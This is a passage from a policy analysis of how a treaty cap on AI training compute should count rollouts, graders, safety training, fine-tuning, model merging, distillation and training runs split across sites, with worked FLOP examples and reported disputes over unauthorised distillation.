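But the Tülu case does not fit the test very well. Some of the answers came from Tülu itself, so they depended on the model's state and should have been counted under the second question. The study leaves them out because they could be reused. A rollout can depend on the model's state and still be reusable. Reflection AI, for instance, began Beam's reinforcement learning from a version fine-tuned on an earlier model's successful attempts.

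A developer could exploit this ambiguity by generating all its rollouts before training on any of them. Suppose the example project's developer freezes a copy of its model, generates all 500 billion tokens of rollouts, has them graded and saves the best as a dataset. It could then describe 10^23 FLOP of generation and grading as the production of reusable data. Training on old rollouts may work less well, but there is no natural point at which a rollout becomes too old to belong to the run. In Beam's case, the average token was already five versions behind the model that trained on it, and a single long rollout could span several versions.

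A cap would work better if what counts depended on who made the material and why. If a developer produces or scores training examples for a model, or pays someone else to do so, the computation should count whether or not the examples have another use. Inspectors can check this against job records and contracts, whereas reusability depends on what another developer might have done.

### Rollouts

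The count should include all rollouts, even those the developer discards. The study by Erben and colleagues is again inconsistent on this point. Its annex allows developers to leave out computation whose outputs never feed into an update. Read literally, this would exempt four fifths of the example project's rollouts and reduce the compute counted for them from 5 × 10^22 to 10^22. Yet the study counts all of AlphaGo Zero's search, even though most of the positions searched never became training examples. The Commission's rule on synthetic data, which also counts discarded samples, is more consistent.

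Leaving rollouts out would also distort comparisons between developers. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, looked for the best way to divide a fixed reinforcement learning compute budget between generating rollouts, grading them and updating the model. The best runs spent about 72 per cent of the budget on updates with simple rule-based scoring, and about 44 per cent with a learned grader. If a rule counted only updates, two runs of 10^23 FLOP could be recorded as 7.2 × 10^22 and 4.4 × 10^22 FLOP. The exact shares may not carry over to large runs, because the experiments used models of at most 7 billion parameters, trained only small added components and generated just two attempts per task. Leaving out generation can similarly distort comparisons between training methods, and *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) counts it.

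That paper also mixes other training data into its reinforcement learning updates. A treaty with a separate limit for post-training, such as the draft by Scher and colleagues, would need a rule for classifying a run that combines reinforcement learning with other training. Counting the whole run toward the post-training limit would be simplest, and would stop a developer from relabelling part of its reinforcement learning as ordinary training.

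Tokens are easy to count in a single exchange but harder to count when a model works on a task over many turns. The model reads the output of its tools and generates its own text, and both require forward passes. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reprocessing earlier text after every weight update, so that the stored results match the new weights. Suppose a rollout has ten turns of 10,000 tokens and the weights change after each turn. The model then processes 100,000 new tokens and reprocesses another 450,000. If the example project worked this way, its rollouts would take 2.75 × 10^23 FLOP instead of 5 × 10^22. Counting each token once is the better convention because the repeated passes, like the recomputation that the Commission leaves out, add no new attempts to learn from.

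*ROSE* (2026) proposes temporarily using chips from a company's customer-serving clusters for reinforcement learning when demand for rollouts is high. Those clusters may be in a different data centre from the main training cluster, and their chips would do the same kind of work for customers and for training. An inspector could not distinguish the two uses by chip activity alone, so the treaty should require a record of where every rollout came from. Keeping this record seems technically manageable, because Reflection AI already recorded which version of Beam had produced each token.

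### Running a grader

The case for counting the grader's forward passes is almost as strong as the case for counting rollouts, because the developer can't update the model without scores. If grading compute weren't counted, developers would also have a reason to use much larger graders. Replacing the example project's 50-billion-parameter grader with a 200-billion-parameter one would raise grading compute from 5 × 10^22 to 2 × 10^23 FLOP and might produce a better model, but the counted total would stay the same.

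Erben and colleagues would count a frozen grader's passes when it runs inside the training loop. But they leave out the compute GPT-4o used to rate Tülu's answers, because those ratings formed a reusable dataset. The grader does the same job in both cases, so the treaty should count both.

Some graders use little compute. Wilhelm and Kao treat rule-based scoring as using almost none, since a short program can compare a model's answer with the correct one. Reflection AI combined rule-based scoring with a judge model. Automated tests checked Beam's solutions to programming tasks, and the judge model then reviewed the passing solutions for signs of cheating. It read only the final changes to the code, so it processed far fewer tokens than Beam had generated. A treaty should count the tokens a grader processes rather than all the tokens the model generated.

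Records of grading may be in a different place from records of training. *Mellum2 Technical Report* describes graders that can run on a separate cluster, where they do not compete with the training job for chips. A developer that rents its grader from another company may not know how many parameters the grader has. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* would accept a reasonable estimate, such as one based on the market price of compute. Under a cap, it would be safer to require the supplier to tell inspectors the parameter count in confidence and, if the supplier refuses, to count a deliberately high amount of compute per token against the developer.

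### Training a grader

Training a grader contributes less directly to the final model. The Commission doesn't count that compute. Erben and colleagues also leave it out if the grader is frozen, but they would count the compute used to train both the grader and the model if the two improve each other during training.

Epoch AI objects that training graders can itself involve millions of model responses, and the quality of the graders' scores largely determines what the main model learns. It notes that OpenAI researchers credited a "universal verifier" and reward models for a gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. A developer trying to evade a cap could put a lot of computation into such a grader, then use comparatively little to train the final model against it.

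Counting all the training compute behind every grader would be too strict. If the example project used its 200-billion-parameter teacher as a grader, the 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP behind that teacher would put the project far over the cap, even if the teacher graded only a few answers. The same general-purpose model might also grade work for hundreds of developers, and nobody knows how much of each developer's results to attribute to that model's training compute.

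A workable compromise is to count any training the developer does to make or improve a grader for the project, but not the earlier training of an existing model the grader is built from. Fine-tuning a 50-billion-parameter grader on 20 billion tokens would then add 6 × 10^21 FLOP. This training should count even if the grader is frozen while the run is under way, since a developer could otherwise freeze it during each day's run and retrain it overnight. If the developer pre-trains a new grader for the project, all of that pre-training should count too.

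### Tools, simulators and training tasks

Models that learn to write software or use a computer need environments to practise in. Each rollout in *CUA-Gym* controls one of 2,000 virtual machines, which the system resets afterwards. Reflection AI spread Beam's environments over more than 20 clusters in four regions. Much of this work is opening files, running programs and checking results on ordinary processors.

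This computation contributes to training, but there are good reasons to leave it out of a FLOP count. Much of it isn't the kind of arithmetic that the cap measures, and the rest is small. Suppose each of the 2,000 machines had four processor cores, each running nonstop at 200 billion operations a second. Over a five-day run, they would perform about 7 × 10^20 operations, less than a thousandth of the example cap. Processor time is also a poor guide to what a model learns. *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared four ways of running practice environments and found that the choice could add thousands of hours of worker time at training scale without changing the model or the scoring.

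The exemption should depend on the kind of work as well as the kind of processor. Some simulators are neural networks, such as a model that plays a customer so that another model can practise answering questions. Their forward passes should count like any other model's, even if the developer runs them on ordinary processors. An inspector may be unable to tell conventional simulations on AI chips from undeclared training, so the developer should have to declare the simulations and show their code before leaving them out of the count.

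Developers also use models to write the practice tasks. Reflection AI filtered several million tasks down to nearly one million for Beam's final run. Models built software environments, judged whether the instructions were clear and looked for ways to pass the tests without solving the problem. In one round of checks on the programming tasks, each criterion took three calls to a model. Epoch AI notes that the developers of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, used other models to generate entire environments, and that current rules do not clearly cover the compute this took.

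Computation used to prepare tasks for one model should count towards that model. It will often be impossible to assign to a single model, however, because a developer may refine the same collection of tasks over several projects. A yearly budget would include all of this computation, as it does with experiments. Under a cap on individual models, the treaty could count the computation used to prepare each task towards the first model trained on it, so that it is at least counted once.

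### Exempting safety training

Developers use some of the same methods to make models safer, for example by rewarding them for refusing to help with a crime. Under a cap, they can't use that compute to make the model more capable. Casper, Bailey and Schreier argue in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that developers should be allowed to leave activities out of the count if their only purpose is to reduce risks to society and they don't also improve the model's capabilities. Their examples include removing child sexual abuse material from training data, training a model to refuse criminal requests and testing it for national-security risks.

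Erben and colleagues advise against exempting safety training because it is often hard to separate from capability training, and because safety techniques can make a model more capable.

Beam shows how hard it is to separate safety training from capability training. Reflection AI trained one version for reasoning and practical tasks and another, the "alignment expert", for helpfulness, safety and conversation, then trained a single model to imitate both. On a test of reasoning over long documents, the alignment expert scored 78.0 and the other version 66.3, so exempting everything that went into the alignment expert would also exempt capability training. The judge that checked for cheating is just as hard to classify. It discouraged the model from deceiving its graders, which is a safety benefit, but it also taught the model to write programs that worked.

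Casper and colleagues acknowledge the problem and propose an audit. The developer would list each exempt activity in a report, calculate its compute, and give evidence that it reduced risk without adding capability. Auditors could ask for test results from before and after the training. But an activity may improve abilities that the tests do not cover, and the developer knows far more than the auditor about its own aims. Under a cap, a mistaken exemption lets the developer train a stronger model than the treaty allows. If the example project's developer persuaded an auditor that its grader was a safety measure, the compute counted for pre-training and reinforcement learning would fall from 1.03 × 10^24 to 9.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which would make the project legal.

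The incentive problem is also fairly small, at least for now. Most definitions already exclude testing a finished model, which changes no weights. Training the example project's model to refuse dangerous requests, using a billion tokens of examples, would take 3 × 10^20 FLOP, or 0.03 per cent of the cap. A fixed allowance would therefore be safer than an open-ended exemption. One per cent of the cap, or 10^22 FLOP, would be enough to fine-tune the example model on about 33 billion tokens. Auditors could still check how the developer used the allowance, but even a false claim would let the developer exceed the cap by no more than 1 per cent.

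## Compute inherited through fine-tuning, merging, synthetic data and distillation

Many developers start from existing weights or train partly on text generated by another model. A count that begins with the developer's own first training step leaves out the compute used to train those earlier models and generate that text.

### The ancestry graph

A model's history can be drawn as a graph. Each point is a computation, such as a pre-training run, a round of fine-tuning or the generation of a dataset. An arrow runs from one point to another if the later computation used weights or data that the earlier one produced. A model's ancestors are all the points from which a path of arrows leads to it.

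The total counted for a model is then the compute used in its own last stage plus the compute used at each of its ancestors. Each ancestor counts once, even if several routes lead from it to the model.

Suppose a developer pre-trains a base model of 50 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP. The developer then trains one copy on 500 billion tokens of code and another on 500 billion tokens of scientific text, using 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP for each. It merges the two copies by averaging their weights, which takes about 10^11 operations, too few to matter.

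- If the base counts once, the total is 6 + 1.5 + 1.5, or 9 × 10^23 FLOP.
- If the base counts along both paths, the total is 7.5 + 7.5, or 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

The first figure is correct and under the example cap. The second is neither, because it includes 6 × 10^23 operations that nobody performed. The error grows quickly with repeated merging, so if the developer split and merged the model ten times, a rule that added both parents' totals at each merge would count the original base's compute 1,024 times.

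Erben and colleagues recommend counting a shared base model once and adding the compute unique to each branch. Under their method, a developer who averages several saved copies from a single run would add only the compute spent between one copy and the next. The European Commission tells providers to include the compute used to produce merged weights but does not mention shared base models, so a treaty would need to state the count-once rule.

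Each point in the graph should be a stretch of training between saved copies, not a named product. DeepSeek built its R1 reasoning model on the base version of V3, then used an R1-series model to generate training data for the finished V3. A graph of product names would show each model as an ancestor of the other, but using dated copies removes this loop. Dated copies also give the right total when a developer returns to an earlier version. For example, a new model that starts from the halfway point of the 6 × 10^23 run inherits only 3 × 10^23.

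The count-once rule gives developers a reason to falsely claim shared ancestors. Two models trained separately from scratch with 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP each count as 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP when merged. If the developer falsely claimed that both came from one base of 6 × 10^23 FLOP, the total would fall to 9 × 10^23. Inspectors could ask for a digital fingerprint of the base's weights, registered before either branch began. Some developers already keep part of the necessary record. *Thomson*, for example, includes a separate compute breakdown for Snowdon, the model from the preceding training stage.

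### Fine-tuning

For a fine-tuned model, a treaty could count the base model's total compute plus the new training compute, the new compute alone, or the new compute only once it passes some share of the base model's total. The table applies these rules to a base model trained with 9.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

| Further training | Full inheritance | Added compute only | 15% trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the base's compute | 9.6 × 10^23, legal | 9.5 × 10^21, legal | 9.5 × 10^23, legal |
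| 10% | 1.05 × 10^24, breach | 9.5 × 10^22, legal | 9.5 × 10^23, legal |
| 20% | 1.14 × 10^24, breach | 1.9 × 10^23, legal | 1.14 × 10^24, breach |
| Five companies in turn, 20% each | 1.9 × 10^24, breach | 1.9 × 10^23 each, legal | 1.9 × 10^24, breach |

Counting only added compute is easiest, since a company needs only its own records. But it doesn't limit the total compute used to produce the final model, because any number of companies can each add a legal amount.

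Full inheritance limits the final model, but it would also cover many people who make only small changes to a model. Pistillo and Villalobos report that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used in pre-training, and sometimes less than 0.01 per cent. At the end of 2024, Hugging Face listed more than a million models, including over 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama.

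A proportional trigger would spare most of these users. The EU's one-third rule is one example, and Pistillo and Villalobos propose a lower trigger of 15 per cent for the American reporting threshold. To separate ordinary fine-tuning from retraining presented as fine-tuning, they look for the smallest amount of extra compute that produces a detectable general improvement.

Their calculation starts from the data behind the Chinchilla rule. Loss in those data varies by about 1 per cent for reasons unrelated to compute, so they need a fall of about 2 per cent to be 95 per cent confident that a model has improved. They assume that loss is proportional to compute to the power of −0.15. To reduce loss by 2 per cent, a developer must therefore multiply compute by 0.98^(−1/0.15), or 1.144, an increase of 14.4 per cent, which they round up to 15.

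This figure depends heavily on the exponent. With Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of about 0.05, the same 2 per cent fall would take about 50 per cent more compute. The Chinchilla data also come from pre-training, where a developer can enlarge the model as well as the dataset. A company that fine-tunes an existing model usually keeps the model's size fixed and chooses data for a particular purpose.

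Fine-tuning can also greatly improve a particular skill with far less than 15 per cent of a model's original training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves show three families of models whose test scores rose after fine-tuning with less than a tenth of their original compute. They also mention a method that can dramatically improve performance with 0.1 to 1 per cent. Erben and colleagues describe a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 45 to 68 per cent after further training with about 2 per cent of its original compute. The 15 per cent trigger would miss changes like these, though it may be a reasonable sign of general improvement.

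Pistillo and Villalobos give an example that doesn't seem to follow from their rule. They write that a 15 per cent trigger would make models of 1.5 × 10^25 operations subject to the American threshold of 10^26. Under their rule, such a model would need another 8.5 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning to reach that threshold.

Under a cap, the trigger would in effect raise the limit by 15 per cent for any developer who planned ahead. The developer could stop pre-training just short of 10^24 FLOP, call the next 14 per cent "fine-tuning" and finish with almost 1.14 × 10^24 FLOP. Pistillo and Villalobos would add up fine-tuning done in instalments, so a developer could not avoid the trigger by splitting the work into small steps.

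Full inheritance with a flat addition for small changes would avoid this. The original developer would register its model's total compute plus 1 per cent, so a base of 9.3 × 10^23 FLOP would be registered as 9.4 × 10^23. Anyone who fine-tuned the model with less than 1 per cent of its compute could use the registered figure without filing anything. Larger changes, including small ones that together passed 1 per cent, would need a proper count. Models already over the cap when the treaty began would still need a separate allowance, such as the limit on post-training in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

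### Merging and enlarging models

A merged model may not have the combined capabilities of its branches, even though their compute is added together. In the earlier example, the merged model has no more parameters than either branch. Both branches inherited the same knowledge from the base, and averaging can weaken what only one of them learned. If the developer had instead trained one copy on the code and then on the scientific text, the second round could have built on the first.

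Erben and colleagues, citing research by Khalifa and colleagues, conclude that merging yields diminishing returns for the compute used. They do not say how quickly the returns diminish, so a treaty could not use their finding to calculate a discount. They also worry that counting too much compute for merged models would discourage a useful technique, since some large developers routinely merge parallel branches.

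The count-once rule largely resolves that worry, because it counts compute the same way for merging as for ordinary training. A developer with 3 × 10^23 FLOP left after training the base model can use it all on one copy or divide it between two copies and merge them, and the total is the same. That total may overstate what a merged model can do, but the developer can choose whichever method works better.

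For models assembled from existing parts, Erben and colleagues suggest counting only the compute of the largest part instead. If ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, were joined in a mixture-of-experts model, the result would count as 10^25 FLOP rather than 10^26. They reason that the joined model probably just makes better use of abilities its parts already had. But they admit that developers could hide compute this way, and that regulators might then have to add up the compute of all the parts.

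Under a cap, it would be safer to add up the training compute of all the merged models from the start. Otherwise, a developer could train ten models with 9 × 10^23 FLOP each, merge them, and declare 9 × 10^23 FLOP for a model that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission's rule on combined weights would count the compute of all ten.

A developer can also enlarge a trained model by copying its parameters into part of a bigger one and training the result. Pistillo and Villalobos cite studies in which this saved between 20 and 76 per cent of the compute needed to reach the same performance, and they recommend lower thresholds for such models. With a 76 per cent saving, the example cap would fall to 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP for these models. But a treaty with a separate limit for each efficient method would soon need dozens of limits, and inspectors would have to agree on how much compute each method saved.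 It is simpler to count the operations performed and lower the cap for everyone as methods improve.

### What to charge for synthetic data

Data raises a harder problem because a student model can learn from a teacher model's text without inheriting any of its weights. Erben and colleagues point out that synthetic data involves compute at three stages: training the teacher, running it to generate the text, and training the student on that text. Training the student is ordinary training compute and belongs in any count. The first two stages have no equivalent when people write the text.

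The table applies five possible counting rules to the example project, whose teacher took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train and generated a trillion tokens. The totals depend on whether the treaty also counts rollouts and grading.

| Charge for the teacher | Amount | Total with weight updates only | Total with rollouts and grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 9.3 × 10^23 | 1.03 × 10^24 |
| Generating the tokens kept | 1.0 × 10^23 | 1.03 × 10^24 | 1.13 × 10^24 |
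| Generating all the tokens | 4.0 × 10^23 | 1.33 × 10^24 | 1.43 × 10^24 |
| All generation and 1% of the teacher's training | 5.2 × 10^23 | 1.45 × 10^24 | 1.55 × 10^24 |
| All generation and all the teacher's training | 1.24 × 10^25 | 1.33 × 10^25 | 1.34 × 10^25 |

Erben and colleagues would count no compute for reusable data. They also say it is hard to tell whether a dataset contains machine-written text, or how much compute went into that text. Their example is UltraFeedback, a dataset made with 17 models, many of them closed and trained with undisclosed amounts of compute.

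Erben and colleagues make an exception when the teacher supplies "soft labels", which are its probabilities for every possible next token. They would count the compute used to run the teacher, because they regard the labels as part of the student's training. A student learns more from soft labels than from a single chosen token. If the example project's teacher supplied them for all 3 trillion tokens of pre-training text, running it would take 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is more than the cap.

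A developer could avoid having this compute counted by using the teacher to generate text instead, or by saving its probabilities as a reusable dataset. The rule suggested for rollouts would prevent both, because it applies whether or not the output can be reused.

The charge for generation is fairly easy to check, because it depends only on the teacher's active parameters and the number of tokens in its logs. But it is a poor measure of what the student gains. A teacher with 8 billion active parameters could generate the same trillion tokens for 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP, a twenty-fifth of the example project's charge, and its text might be just as useful if it was a large mixture-of-experts model.

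There is no good way to choose the share in the compromise that charges a project for part of the teacher's training compute. The 1 per cent in the table assumes that the teacher generated 100 trillion tokens for all its users, of which the project took one trillion. If the project had been the teacher's first customer, its share would have started at 100 per cent and fallen as others used the teacher. A model over the cap could therefore become legal because other users had generated more tokens with its teacher. Generating output also doesn't reduce the teacher's capabilities, so a student trained on 1 per cent of that output may acquire far more than 1 per cent of those capabilities.

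### The distillation loophole

In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier argue that the teacher's training should also count, because it is integral to the student's development and capabilities even though it doesn't directly change the student's weights. They credit the Commission's draft guidelines with counting teacher models, but the final text excludes the teachers' training.

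Their main example of the distillation loophole is DeepSeek-V3. They write that DeepSeek produced it partly by distilling the more powerful R1, and that its widely quoted $6 million budget leaves out R1's training. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 supports the basic point. It describes using an internal R1 model to generate reasoning data and states that the cost figure covers only V3's official training, not earlier research and experiments.

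The missing amount may be smaller than the example suggests, because DeepSeek built the released R1 on V3's base model. If the internal teacher had the same base, the count-once rule would add only the teacher's later training. For the related R1-Zero, Epoch AI estimated that reinforcement learning used about a fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training. If the internal teacher had an older base, that base's pre-training would count too.

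*Distillation Scaling Laws* supports the concern about teachers more strongly. It found that distillation beats ordinary training, up to a certain amount of compute, if a teacher already exists or will teach many students. A developer that would have to train a teacher for just one student does better to put all its compute into ordinary training. The saving therefore comes largely from using a teacher that has already been trained, and a narrow count leaves out the compute used to train it.

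Estimates of how much compute distillation saves vary widely. Pistillo and Villalobos put the saving at up to about tenfold, based mostly on studies from 2018 to 2023. They cite student models such as Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that learned from two OpenAI models, and TinyBERT, which was 7.5 times smaller than its teacher. But a student a tenth of its teacher's size isn't necessarily as capable. In a comparison of models with equal performance, the best distilled models needed 60 per cent less compute, a 2.5-fold saving.

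Two proposals would adjust reporting thresholds for distilled models. One would regulate any student model whose teacher model is above the threshold, whatever the student's own total compute. The other would lower the threshold tenfold for distilled models, to 10^23 FLOP under the example cap. The example project would fail both tests. Neither test depends on how much the student learned from its teacher, so a single batch of teacher-written examples could change a model's legal status.

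### The exemption for open resources

Casper and colleagues would exempt the compute behind existing resources that anyone can obtain for free, because records of where open models and datasets came from are often inconsistent and these resources already provide a "zero-effort capability floor". If the example project's teacher were an open-weight model from another company, the exemption would remove the teacher's 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP of training from the project's total. The 4.0 × 10^23 FLOP for generating text would still count, because the developer used that compute.

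They note that a developer could abuse this by publishing a half-finished model and then continuing to train it, so they suggest that regulators still count resources the same developer released within, for example, the six months before it began the new model. Applied to the Commission's exemption for public synthetic data, this exception would stop a developer from exempting its dataset by publishing it the day before training.

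It would not be enough under a cap. A developer could release a base model trained with 9 × 10^23 FLOP, wait seven months and add another 9 × 10^23. Another company would not have to wait, so the two could take turns training each other's open models, and each could declare only its own latest contribution.

The argument about a capability floor is strongest for models that existed when the treaty began, because a cap can't remove capabilities that everyone already has. A treaty could limit the exemption to a fixed list of models and datasets from before that date. Anyone building on a later open model would have to count all the compute behind it, which its developer should already have registered.

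Casper and colleagues' principles would count what a developer buys from outside providers. They do not specify whether a developer that trains a model on a million answers bought from a closed model should also count the compute used to train that closed model.

### Charging the whole causal history

A recursive rule would remove most of these choices. A model's total would include every computation in its causal history, including the training of any model that may have generated some of its data, the training of that model's own teachers, and so on. A 2023 version would trace this history back to before September 2021. Under its safe harbour, developers would not have to account for their inputs any further if they started from random weights and used only data that they could prove existed before that date.

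This rule is complete in principle, and a developer could not avoid it by passing work through a chain of companies. It also makes the developer responsible for tracing its data, so the developer would gain nothing by losing the records.

But web text already contains a lot of model output. Suppose that 1 per cent of the example project's other 2.75 trillion tokens came from chatbots and that the developer did not know which ones. If those chatbots were as large as the project's teacher, generating the text would have taken only about 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP. Under the recursive rule, however, the project would inherit the full training compute of every chatbot. A single page written by a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP would put it twenty times over the cap. Almost any model trained on recent web text would then be illegal, and regulators could no longer use the count to tell large projects from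 small ones.

A developer could use the safe harbour by training only on text from before September 2021, but the model would know nothing about later events, laws or scientific results. Many developers also could not prove the age of every document in an old collection.

Counting all of a teacher's training compute toward its students would bar small, harmless models too, even if the rule covered only deliberate distillation. Suppose a company trains a spelling corrector with 100 million parameters on 2 billion tokens from the example project's teacher. This takes 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP, about a millionth of the cap. If the student inherited all of the teacher's compute, the company would have to declare more than 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

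### Disputes over unauthorised distillation

Developers now accuse one another of large-scale distillation, which gives some idea of how these rules would work in practice. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying* gives Anthropic's figures for each company: more than 13 million exchanges for MiniMax, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 150,000 for DeepSeek.

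Even campaigns of this size would use little compute for generation. Assuming 2,000 tokens per exchange and a teacher as large as the example project's, all 16 million exchanges would take about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, or 1.3 per cent of the cap. DeepSeek's part would take about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. Anthropic claims that distillation lets competitors acquire powerful capabilities in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost. It has a commercial interest in that claim, but if the claim is roughly right, counting only the compute used for generation would miss most of what the students gained.

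The accusations also show how hard it can be to trace data. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic described one proxy network that controlled more than 20,000 accounts and mixed extraction requests with ordinary ones. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes an OpenAI letter to Congress about companies that use "third-party routers" to get around OpenAI's access restrictions. The teacher model's owner may see only a reseller's name, and the student model's developer has an incentive to keep poor records.

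Outsiders often cannot tell whether an accusation of distillation is true. Anthropic alleged that operators linked to Alibaba held 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between April and June 2026. Alibaba denied wrongdoing, and nobody had independently verified the claim, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic-Alibaba dispute puts AI distillation under spotlight*. In October 2026, The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* reported, based on unnamed sources, that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Similar answers would not prove distillation, since two models can learn the same things from the same public text.

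The owner of a teacher model can still detect some of this activity. Hindustan Times' *Chinese AI giants DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* describes an OpenAI investigation that began with 16,000 requests over two days in July and led to a network of more than 15,000 users. It also reports Anthropic's claim that new safeguards had cut the data collected in suspected campaigns by 90 to 99 per cent. A treaty could require companies to tell inspectors about customers that request large amounts of text suitable for training.

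The counting rule should be the same whether or not the teacher's owner gave permission, because a student learns as much from answers its developer paid for as from answers obtained through fake accounts. A rule that covered only unauthorised distillation would also look like protection for a few American companies, which, as Computer Weekly notes, are themselves accused of training on other people's work without permission.

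### A narrower rule for teachers

A workable rule would count all the compute used to produce a model's weights, with each ancestor model counted once. It would also count the compute used to generate any synthetic data that the developer made or paid for, including discarded samples. If the developer or a partner trained a teacher or grader for the project, that training would count too.

For other teachers, a yes-or-no condition would work better than adding part of their training to the total. The treaty could forbid developers to use data deliberately collected from an over-cap model to train any student that uses more than a tenth of the compute cap. The tenth comes from Pistillo and Villalobos's highest general estimate of how much distillation reduces training compute. If the reduction is at most tenfold, a student trained with 10^23 FLOP should be no more capable than an ordinary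 model trained at the cap. The condition would permit the spelling corrector and forbid the example project, unless its developer found a smaller teacher. It would not affect a model whose training data merely included chatbot text from the web.

The margin of safety is uncertain. Pistillo and Villalobos also cite MiniMA, a small model distilled from a version of Llama with a fiftieth of the compute, though it may not have been as capable as its teacher. If later studies found savings above tenfold at equal capability, the limit for student models would have to be lowered.

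Inspectors would also need a default for bought datasets of unknown origin. They could count every token as if a teacher model with 200 billion parameters had generated it. A dataset of 100 billion tokens would then add 4 × 10^22 FLOP, or 4 per cent of the cap. This would give developers a reason to ask suppliers for records, but in most cases it would not make the model illegal.

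## Counting split training runs as one

A rule that adds up all the compute behind a model works only if it also defines which pieces of work belong together. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues limits each training run, but its articles on training have no clause that adds runs together, so the three legal runs in an earlier example could produce a model trained with 1.08 × 10^24 FLOP. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on governing training across many sites, warns of "compute structuring", or splitting work to stay under a limit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares this to structuring in finance, where people split transactions to evade money-laundering rules.

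A treaty therefore needs an aggregation clause, which could use any of four tests:

- common weights: one piece of work starts from weights that another produced, or the developer combines their results;
- common plan: the people involved meant the pieces to serve one model;
- common control: the same people decide what both sets of chips do;
- closeness in time: the pieces fall within a set period.

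### Runs that stop and resume

Shared weights are the best test of whether to count a run that stops and restarts under a new name as one run. If the second run begins with weights from the first, the clause should add their compute together, however long the gap. A test based on closeness in time would work badly, since a developer could avoid it by waiting.

Inspectors would ask for a digital fingerprint of the starting weights and compare it with the fingerprints of registered checkpoints (saved copies of a model). They could also ask for the training software's saved state, which includes the running averages it uses to set the size of each change to the weights. A developer resuming a run normally reloads these averages, while one fine-tuning a finished model usually starts them afresh.

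The clause should apply to the draft's lower threshold as well as its cap. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval, but two successive runs of 6 × 10^21 FLOP on the same weights should count as one run of 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP and need approval.

Most interruptions have innocent causes. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) presents a method that lets some groups of chips keep training when others fail. With frequent simulated failures, it kept useful work at 88 per cent of the maximum, compared with 58 per cent for a more conventional method. Jobs also move for business reasons. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a network that allocates pre-training, fine-tuning and other work among sites to keep chips busy. Counting by weights does not harm honest developers, because an interrupted run has the same total as an uninterrupted one, apart from any repeated work.

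### Parallel runs that a developer later combines

A merged model's training compute includes the compute used for all its branches, but two runs of 6 × 10^23 FLOP from separate starting points share no weights until the developer combines them, and by then it is too late to stop the training. The clause should therefore require developers to declare at the start of each run whether they plan to merge the resulting model with another, and to register the combined compute before merging.

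Parallel runs differ from a single run at several sites only in how often the sites exchange results. In ordinary training, the chips exchange corrections at every step. With the DiLoCo method, each site trains its own copy of the model for a while, and then the sites average their changes. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), sites can go up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of performance. If the clause depended on that frequency, governments would have to argue about how many steps make two runs separate. It is simpler to count runs as one whenever the plan is to combine them.

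The evidence would include the plan for dividing the training data, any schedule for exchanges, and model designs similar enough for their weights to be averaged. Similar designs are weak evidence by themselves, since developers often train several versions of a model at the same time to compare settings. Under a lineage cap, those runs should be counted separately unless one uses another's weights or outputs.

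### Training across distant sites

Large companies no longer have to carry out a large run at one site, so inspectors cannot assume that the work at each site is a separate run. Li, Golden and colleagues (2026) report in *ScaleAcross Explorer* that Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 chips in one building and Llama 4 on more than 100,000 across several buildings. They are now studying how to train across regions that may be more than 200 kilometres apart.

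Nvidia has already trained a model with 340 billion parameters at two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart. With roughly 3,000 chips in total, the pair worked at over 96 per cent of the speed of a single site. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes its linked data centres as "a network of sites supporting that one job". The two sites are roughly 700 miles apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*

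Companies have an innocent reason to split a training run across sites, since no single place may have enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* examines a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run across 23 sites, connected by 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre. The distance would add at most five days to a 100-day run, and the network would add less than 1 per cent to the cost of building the data centres. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single campuses where they can get enough power.

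Smaller groups can also train together over ordinary internet connections. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens by participants who could join and leave as they liked. The standard formula gives about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly half the example cap. The model's test scores were broadly competitive with those of similar models trained in data centres, though those models used different data and methods.

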